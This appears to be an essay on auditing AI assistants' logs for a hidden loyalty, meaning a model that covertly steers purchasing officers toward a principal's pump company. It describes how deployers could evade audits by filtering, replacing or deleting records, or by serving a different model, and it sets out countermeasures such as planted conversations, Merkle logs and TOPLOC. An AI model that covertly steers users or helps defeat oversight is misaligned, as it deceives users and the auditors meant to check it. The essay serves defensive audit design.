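- Some business contracts require zero retention, which generally means that the provider doesn't store prompts and replies after answering.
- Other business customers let the provider store their conversations but restrict who may read them.
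- Government agencies may run a model on their own or classified networks, so the records never reach the developer.
- Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it locally, with or without a log.
- Some services process encrypted requests in sealed hardware that even the operator can't look into.

These arrangements exist for good reasons, since a ministry shouldn't send its defense plans to a software company's archive. But the people whose decisions are most worth influencing are also the most likely to be protected this way. A model secretly loyal to a foreign government would help it more by slanting one official's briefing than by slanting thousands of homework answers, and a model that secretly promotes a company's pumps has to reach people with the budget to buy them.

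Suppose 20% of the pump assistant's traffic comes from business accounts, and 90% of the steered officers use one. An outsider who can study only the consumer traffic would then face these numbers:

- 70 × 0.10 = 7 steered conversations a day
- 7 ÷ 8,000,000 ≈ 0.9 per million
- 250,000 × 0.9 per million ≈ 0.2 steered conversations in a sample as large as those in Anthropic's pilot

The sample would have about an 80% chance of containing no steered conversations, compared with 17% if it covered all traffic. With a perfect judge, the auditor would need about 3.4 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one, eight times as many as if the sample covered all traffic. If the loyalty were active only in business accounts, no amount of consumer traffic would reveal it.

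Customers could fill part of this gap. A manufacturer that keeps its own copies knows which conversations came from purchasing officers and which led to an order, so it doesn't have to guess whether they met the condition. Suppose its officers asked the assistant about 10 real purchases, each time choosing among four equally good makers. An honest assistant would put the principal's firm first 2 or 3 times, while a loyal assistant would do so about 8 times. An honest assistant would reach 8 or more by chance in only about 1 in 2,400 such sets.

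Manufacturers are rarely equal, and the firm may suit that manufacturer best. If thousands of customers each ran the check, a few would also get a false alarm. But several customers could compare their counts without sharing any conversations, and an industry association or a government's procurement office could organize the comparison. Customers with zero-retention contracts could still take part if they keep their own records.

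### How much access is enough

The case for wider access is that a company can't credibly clear itself of a loyalty its own leaders may have planted. Users would benefit from an outside check too, since they get the slanted advice. But wider access would also let strangers read users' conversations, and most users have done nothing to justify that. Li's experiment suggests that deleting names wouldn't be enough to protect them, and people who expect their conversations to be read may stop asking about an illness or a failing business.

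Privacy is a strong reason not to publish transcripts or give outsiders copies to keep, but a weaker reason to refuse a targeted search on the deployer's own machines. In the purchasing stratum, an independent judge model would have to check about 5,350 conversations for a 95% chance of finding a steered one, and it would flag about 8. An auditor could read those 8 on site, under a duty of confidentiality, and leave with only the counts. This would intrude far less than releasing 428,000 random conversations, and would be more likely to show whether the assistant favors the pump company.

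## When the deployer chooses which logs to share

Even a well-aimed search of the purchasing conversations fails if someone has already removed the evidence. The loyalty appears so rarely that a deployer could hide a whole day of it by deleting 70 of 10 million records. The auditor would then receive a filtered log, meaning one in which someone has removed or altered records.

A clean result is weaker evidence if the deployer might have filtered the log. Suppose an auditor starts with even odds that the model has a hidden loyalty. If the log is unfiltered, 428,000 clean conversations move the odds to 20 to 1 against the loyalty, because a loyal model would produce a sample that clean only 5% of the time. Now suppose that a deployer with a loyal model would filter the log half the time. The auditor would then receive a clean sample 52.5% of the time (always when the deployer filters and 5%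 of the time when it doesn't), so the same sample would move the odds only to about 1.9 to 1.

### Why records go missing

Many omissions have good reasons. Users delete conversations, business contracts forbid storage, and staff remove personal details before sharing records with outsiders. Others are careless, as when a faulty export program skips every conversation that includes a web search. Some are deliberate, because the deployer knows what the records would show.

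If a conversation about industrial pumps is missing, the officer's employer may have asked for deletion after a week, the export program may have failed on the two web searches, or someone may have removed the record to protect the principal. The gap may look the same to an auditor in all three cases. A deployer can also hide a deliberate omission behind a reasonable rule, such as leaving out all conversations that name a supplier on the grounds that they contain trade secrets.

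The principal can also exploit legitimate reasons for removing logs. An agent of the principal who uses a code word to activate a loyalty can delete the conversation afterwards, as any other user can. The deployer may then remove the only evidence in good faith.

An auditor can't tell why records are missing from how many are missing. A fault that loses 1% of records at random removes 100,000 conversations a day but barely changes the measured rate of steering, while deleting 70 carefully chosen conversations makes the rate look like zero. The auditor therefore needs to know how the missing records differ from the rest, which is hard to learn from the log alone.

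An auditor may be able to detect a crude filter. Suppose the deployer removes every purchasing conversation that a judge flags for steering toward the principal's firm. With the error rates used earlier, this would delete 56 steered conversations a day and about 100 unsteered ones. An auditor with a similar judge would then find almost no flags for the principal's firm and about 100 for the matched control. The deployer could avoid this by having someone read the roughly 156 flagged conversations and delete only the steered ones, which would take less than a day.

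### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

A copyright case in New York raised the question of who selects the logs. The New York Times, the Daily News and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles and letting ChatGPT reproduce them. The publishers first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough" (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*), and the publishers accepted that number. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works.

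If the pump assistant's deployer ran its own search and gave the auditor 40 conversations, the auditor couldn't check what the search had missed. The auditor also couldn't calculate how often the assistant favors the principal, because that also requires the conversations in which it doesn't.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's proposal in November 2025 and ordered it to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI asked her to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) quotes the company as warning that it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale". OpenAI (2025) argued in a memorandum to the district judge that Wang had called users' privacy concerns sincere but then minimized them.

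District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. According to Lee, the court considered conversations relevant even if they contained none of the publishers' text, since they could show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. Stein thought three measures protected users well enough: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting use of the data by court order. OpenAI writes in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied but still regards the demand as an invasion of its users' privacy.

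The ruling settled who would choose the records, but not whether the sample was complete. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI. Their motion, by News Plaintiffs (2026), is one side's account, but it shows how many ways a sample can change between selection and delivery:

- OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. The motion quotes Wang as calling the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January.
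- More than a million of the selected conversations had disappeared before delivery, so OpenAI substituted others. The publishers blame deletions that continued after Wang had ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve its logs.
- OpenAI replaced another 731,402 conversations because of what it called a processing error. The publishers claim that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages.

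The first of these gaps came from an effort to protect privacy and the third from an apparent error, but the publishers suspect that all of them were intentional. OpenAI disputes this and told the court that it had neither violated the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search its data (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey’s, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that the publishers had built their case on routine practices and a mischaracterization of events.

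Whatever the cause, replacements on this scale would ruin a search for a rare loyalty. The two groups make up at least 8.7% of the sample. If a deployer replaced the same share of 428,000 conversations from the pump assistant, it would replace about 37,000. The original sample would have contained about 3 steered conversations, and the deployer could easily include them among those it replaced.

The two sides also disagree about what was technically possible. OpenAI told the court in 2025 that it had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers claim that a company witness's testimony in April 2026 showed otherwise, and that OpenAI already had 78 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI says those conversations came from the same source as the 20 million. An outsider can rarely check a claim that a search is too difficult, so an auditor should ask for a list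 of the deployer's log stores and search tools before requesting any records.

The two sides can explain an event differently even when both observed it. In November 2024, the publishers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results from a machine set up for the case. OpenAI says that a configuration change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive, and that no actual data was lost.

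The period the logs cover also matters. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. Later logs alone would have understated how often ChatGPT had reproduced such text before the filter. Similarly, a deployer that had quietly replaced a secretly loyal model could share complete and accurate logs only from after the replacement.

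### Facebook's missing users and Volkswagen's software

Facebook gave academics a large dataset on how people viewed and shared links, which they used to study misinformation. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that its figures didn't match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. The dataset had left out about half of Facebook's US users, those whose activity didn't indicate their political leanings clearly enough. Facebook apologized and blamed a technical error.

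If that explanation is right, the omission was careless, but it still biased the data. The remaining users were more politically engaged than the full population, so studies of American users could have overstated the role of politics. Giglietto found the problem by comparing the data with a second set of figures. Facebook had produced both sets, so a company that wanted to deceive researchers could have made them agree.

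Volkswagen deliberately cheated on emissions tests by installing software in its diesel cars that detected an official test and turned the pollution controls fully on. The laboratory measurements were real, but they didn't represent normal driving. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted about 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat about 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit, which made it a useful control.

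Volkswagen first attributed the results to technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It did not admit using the software until September 2015, more than a year after the researchers published their findings, when US regulators were threatening not to approve its new models. The measurements had shown the gap between test and road results, but establishing the cause took further tests and regulatory pressure.

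An auditor can collect evidence of live use without going through the deployer, either by planting conversations or by asking users for copies of their own.

### Planted conversations

The auditor opens ordinary accounts, talks with the assistant and saves a copy of each conversation. When the log arrives, the auditor checks whether any of these conversations are missing or altered. No user's privacy is at risk, since the auditor wrote the messages.

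If the deployer has lost or deleted a random 1% of records, the chance that all 300 planted conversations survive is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The check therefore has a 95% chance of finding the loss. But it is much weaker against a filter that removes only steered conversations. If the planted conversations resemble ordinary traffic, each has a 7 in a million chance of being steered:

- 300 × 7 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0021
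- The chance that the filter removes at least one is about 0.2%.

The result depends on what the planted conversations are about.

| Planted conversations | What the deployer removes | Share of them removed | Chance that at least 1 of 300 is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any subject | A random 1% of records | 1% | 95% |
| Like ordinary traffic | Steered conversations only | 0.0007% | 0.2% |
| Like ordinary purchasing traffic | Steered conversations only | 0.07% | 19% |
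| All meet the activation condition | Steered conversations only | 70% | Almost 100% |

The auditor would need about 4,280 purchasing conversations for a 95% chance, or three conversations that meet the condition exactly. But an auditor who can write conversations that meet the condition already has the steered replies and doesn't need the log to find them. A missing record adds evidence that someone removed it, and an accidental bias in the model can't explain the removal.

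All of these figures depend on the assistant and the deployer treating the planted conversations as real. A new account that asks 300 questions about pumps and never buys anything would be easy to recognize. The auditor could instead ask real purchasing departments to have the conversations from their usual accounts and pass on copies.

Planting also works best when the auditor gets the whole log. If the deployer shares a random sample of 250,000 from a month's 300 million conversations, the sample will probably contain none of the 300 planted ones, even if the deployer is honest. The auditor would need to ask whether each planted conversation was in the full log from which the deployer drew the sample. Asking reveals which conversations were planted, so the deployer must not be able to change the log afterward.

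### Copies that users keep

Users can provide evidence from situations that the auditor could never have staged. Suppose the deployer deletes all 2,100 steered conversations in a month, and users donate copies of 0.1% of all conversations to the auditor. If donors are no more or less likely than others to have been steered, the calculation is:

- 2,100 × 0.001 = 2.1 deleted conversations among the donations, on average
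- 0.999^2,100 ≈ 12%, the chance that there are none
- 100% − 12% = 88%, the chance of at least one match

This is far better than planting 300 conversations, mainly because 0.1% of a month's traffic is 300,000 conversations. But purchasing officers often work under confidentiality rules and may donate fewer of their conversations than other people. If they donated only 0.01%, the chance of a match would fall to about 19%. An audit aimed at supplier advice should therefore recruit companies that buy supplies as well as the general public.

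Ordinary faults can lose records, so a missing record doesn't prove filtering. If faults lose 1 in 10,000 records, about 30 of the 300,000 donated conversations will be missing from the shared logs. The auditor should read the missing conversations and compare them with the rest. At the ordinary rate of 7 steered conversations per million, the chance that any of those 30 is steered is about 0.02%. If 2 of 32 missing conversations recommend the same pump company without good reason, random data loss is a very unlikely explanation.

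A careless export error is harder to rule out when it affects only some kinds of conversation. For example, an export program that skips conversations with web searches would omit many supplier comparisons, including those with steered recommendations. The auditor can test this explanation by checking whether donated conversations with similar searches but honest recommendations are also missing from the shared logs.

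Donors could also make mistakes or lie. A user may have deleted the conversation from the deployer's system and forgotten about it, and a rival of the pump company could submit a forged transcript. A digital signature would prevent most forgeries. The deployer's software would sign each reply along with the time and the user's message, and the user's copy would include the signature. The auditor could then verify that the software had issued the reply without relying on the deployer's log.

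### Invoices and computing records

Other business records can show that a conversation took place. Companies that use a model through an API usually pay by the amount of text it processes, so each invoice indicates roughly how much activity the log should contain. The assistant's two web searches may also appear in the search provider's records. These records reveal little about what was said, so the auditor can compare them with the log without reading anyone's messages.

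Totals are of limited use for detecting missing conversations when a loyalty is rare. Removing 70 conversations from a day's log changes the total by 0.0007%, and a difference that small could easily come from interrupted replies, repeated requests or rounding. Records of the deployer's electricity or processor use are even less precise. An auditor might be able to tell from them that an entire data center is missing from the log, but not that a few conversations comparing pumps are missing.

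The comparison is much more sensitive when it covers a single customer. If an invoice covers 41 requests and the log contains 40, one record is missing. The customer already has the invoice, so the deployer can't quietly change it. The method doesn't work for consumers who pay a fixed monthly fee, or for free accounts.

A deployer could also leave a record in place but replace the steered reply with an honest one of similar length. The number of requests would still match, and the bill might differ by only a fraction of a cent. An auditor could detect this only with a copy of the original reply or some way to tell that the record had been changed.

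### Logs that reveal later changes

Tamper-evident logs use hashes to expose such changes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, typically 32 bytes. Changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two texts with the same one. The deployer could protect a day's log as follows:

1. Its software adds some random characters to each record and hashes the result. The random characters prevent outsiders from guessing a short conversation and checking the guess against the hash.
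2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many.
3. It repeats the second step until only one hash, called the root, remains.
4. It publishes the root and the number of records where it can't change them later, for instance with several independent archives.

The result is a Merkle tree. If anyone later deletes or alters a record, the remaining data will no longer produce the published root. The deployer has to publish the root widely, since it could otherwise show one root to the auditor and another to users. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to help catch wrongly issued website security certificates.

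The auditor doesn't need the entire log to check one record. Each round of hashing halves the number of hashes, so 10 million records, a number between 2^23 and 2^24, need 24 rounds. For a given record, the deployer supplies the hash that was paired with it in each round. The auditor hashes the record, hashes the result with each of these 24 hashes in order, and checks whether the final hash equals the root. At 32 bytes each, the 24 hashes total 768 bytes.

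This also lets the auditor choose the sample. After the deployer has published the root, the auditor can draw random record numbers, and the deployer has to produce exactly those records with their proofs. If the deployer substitutes other records, as OpenAI did in the copyright case, the auditor will notice. If it fails to produce some, the auditor will know which ones are missing.

If the deployer can't produce 40 of 428,000 sampled records, and the auditor assumes that all 40 contain steering, the rate in the sample could be as high as 93 per million. The pump assistant's rate is only 7 per million, so the auditor needs practically every sampled record to rule out that loyalty without trusting the deployer.

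A tamper-evident log can't show that a record is missing if the deployer never made one, or that someone falsified a reply before it was hashed. A deployer that publishes a root hash every evening could filter the day's records in the afternoon. That is still harder than filtering years of records when an audit begins, because the deployer has to do it every day, including before anyone suspects the model.

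Receipts for users would make it even harder to omit conversations. With each reply, the software could send a signed promise to include the conversation in that day's tree, and the user's app could later request proof that it was included. If apps automatically checked 0.1% of conversations, a deployer that omitted a month's 2,100 steered conversations would again have an 88% chance of failing at least one check. Users wouldn't have to donate any text unless their app found a problem.

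### Proving which model replied

Even in a complete log, the replies may be attributed to the wrong model. The deployer could serve customers the model with the hidden loyalty and give the auditor a clean version for replays. Publishing a hash of the model's weights would commit the deployer to one model, but the auditor would still need evidence that this model produced the logged replies.

The most direct check is for an auditor with access to the weights to rerun the model on the logged input and compare its reply with the recorded one. Models normally choose words partly at random, so the log has to include the settings and random numbers that produced the original reply. Even then, small rounding differences between processors can change a word, and the rest of the reply may change with it.

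*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tolerates these differences. While the model writes, the software stores a compact fingerprint of its internal activity. A checker with the same weights later processes the finished text and compares its own fingerprint with the stored one. Checking takes much less time than writing the reply, because the checker can process all the words at once. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

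Each fingerprint takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens (words or parts of words). If an average conversation contained one 500-token reply, it would need about 4 kilobytes, and the pump assistant's whole daily traffic would need about 41 gigabytes, which would cost very little to store. A loyalty added by a small amount of extra training might be harder to detect than a switch to a different model, so an auditor should test the method on that kind of change first.

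The auditor needs the weights for this check, and many developers won't release them. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by letting the deployer prove, without revealing the weights, that a committed model produced a reply. But such proofs are still slow. *zkPyTorch* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 150 seconds per token for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a 500-token reply would take almost 21 hours. A deployer might manage this for a few disputed replies from a small model, but not for 10 million conversations a day.

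These methods ensure only that the auditor examines the same model that advised the purchasing officers. They cannot detect whether that model has a loyalty, so if the deployer commits to the loyal assistant, every steered reply will pass.

### Recording inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor, could combine these functions by running the committed model, writing and signing each record as it produced the reply, and adding the record to the tree. The deployer's staff couldn't edit a record before it was hashed. If customers' apps accepted only signed replies, the deployer also couldn't send traffic through an unrecorded copy of the model without customers noticing.

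The slowdown seems acceptable. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that sealing Nvidia H100 graphics processors reduced the amount of text they could handle by about 4% to 8%. Such hardware can therefore run much larger models than Google's sealed system for private statistics can. Building a complete service, with web searches, software updates and thousands of machines that must all contribute to the same log, is still harder than running one model on a sealed processor.

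Security is a bigger concern. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000 reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. With it, they extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to prove which program they are running. An attacker with those keys can make an ordinary machine pass for a sealed one. On AMD processors, they extracted keys belonging to software inside the sealed area, but not the processor's own keys. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an outside hacker would struggle to get but a deployer that owns the data center already has.

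In a log audit, the deployer may be the attacker. Sealed hardware would stop an employee who can change files but can't enter the server room from tampering with the logs. To guard against the company's leaders, an independent party would have to inspect the machines or run them in its own building. Donated copies are still useful because they don't depend on the hardware's security.

### The burden on honest deployers

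Deployers can object that these checks treat them all as suspects. Most have no loyalty to hide, yet they would pay for extra storage, security and staff. A large AI company could afford this more easily than a bank that runs someone else's model for its own employees. Auditors could also mistake an accidental fault for deception, so a deployer that admits to losing records may come under more suspicion than one that conceals the loss.

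Users may object too, because making logs easier to audit may mean keeping their conversations for longer. Wang's preservation order of May 2025 affected people who had no part in the lawsuit, and it covered even temporary chats and API replies that OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* calls this "very worrying". Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI described the forced storage of chats that users wanted to delete as an "unprecedented" violation of privacy.

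Tamper-evident logs don't require this kind of storage. When a user deletes a conversation, the deployer can erase the text and the random characters but keep the hash. Nobody can recover or confirm the content from the hash alone. The deployer can also record the reason for the deletion. The hashes for 10 million conversations take up 320 megabytes, so keeping them for years would be cheap. An auditor would see how many records the deployer had erased and when, but could no longer see what they contained.

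Auditors can also work within the normal storage period. OpenAI has told the court that even conversations marked for deletion stay in storage for 30 days. A monthly audit could examine a random sample in that time, and the deployer would then erase the text as usual. Deleting every conversation after the same number of days limits how far back auditors can look, but it doesn't favor one kind of record over another.

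Temporary chats are a harder case. The deployer could run an independent judge on them before deletion and keep only the counts, which would stop an agent of the principal from erasing all trace of a loyalty. But many users choose a temporary chat because they don't want it analyzed further, and nobody could recheck the text if the judge's instructions turned out to be wrong. A reasonable alternative is to leave these chats out and have the auditor state that the results don't cover them.

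Publishing a daily root and letting the auditor choose the sample are among the cheapest and most useful measures. They would add little to the cost of running an assistant with 10 million conversations a day. Sealed hardware and proofs for individual replies cost more, so it makes sense to reserve them for models whose advice could affect an election or a defense contract. Honest deployers would also benefit from the checks, because a clean sample would be stronger evidence in their favor. If the checks reduced the chance of undetected filtering from 50% to 5%, a clean sample would move the odds against a loyalty to about 10 to 1 instead of 1.9 to 1.

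To avoid punishing honest mistakes, the deployer and the auditor can agree in advance on how to treat missing records. In US courts, a judge can order measures to make up for the harm that lost electronic evidence caused the other side, but can tell a jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable only if the party that lost it meant to keep it from being used. An auditor will seldom be able to prove intent, so an audit agreement could rely on timing instead. The deployer would report any losses as soon as it discovered them and let the auditor test its explanation against donated copies. If the deployer hadn't reported a gap before the audit, the auditor would count the missing conversations as steered.
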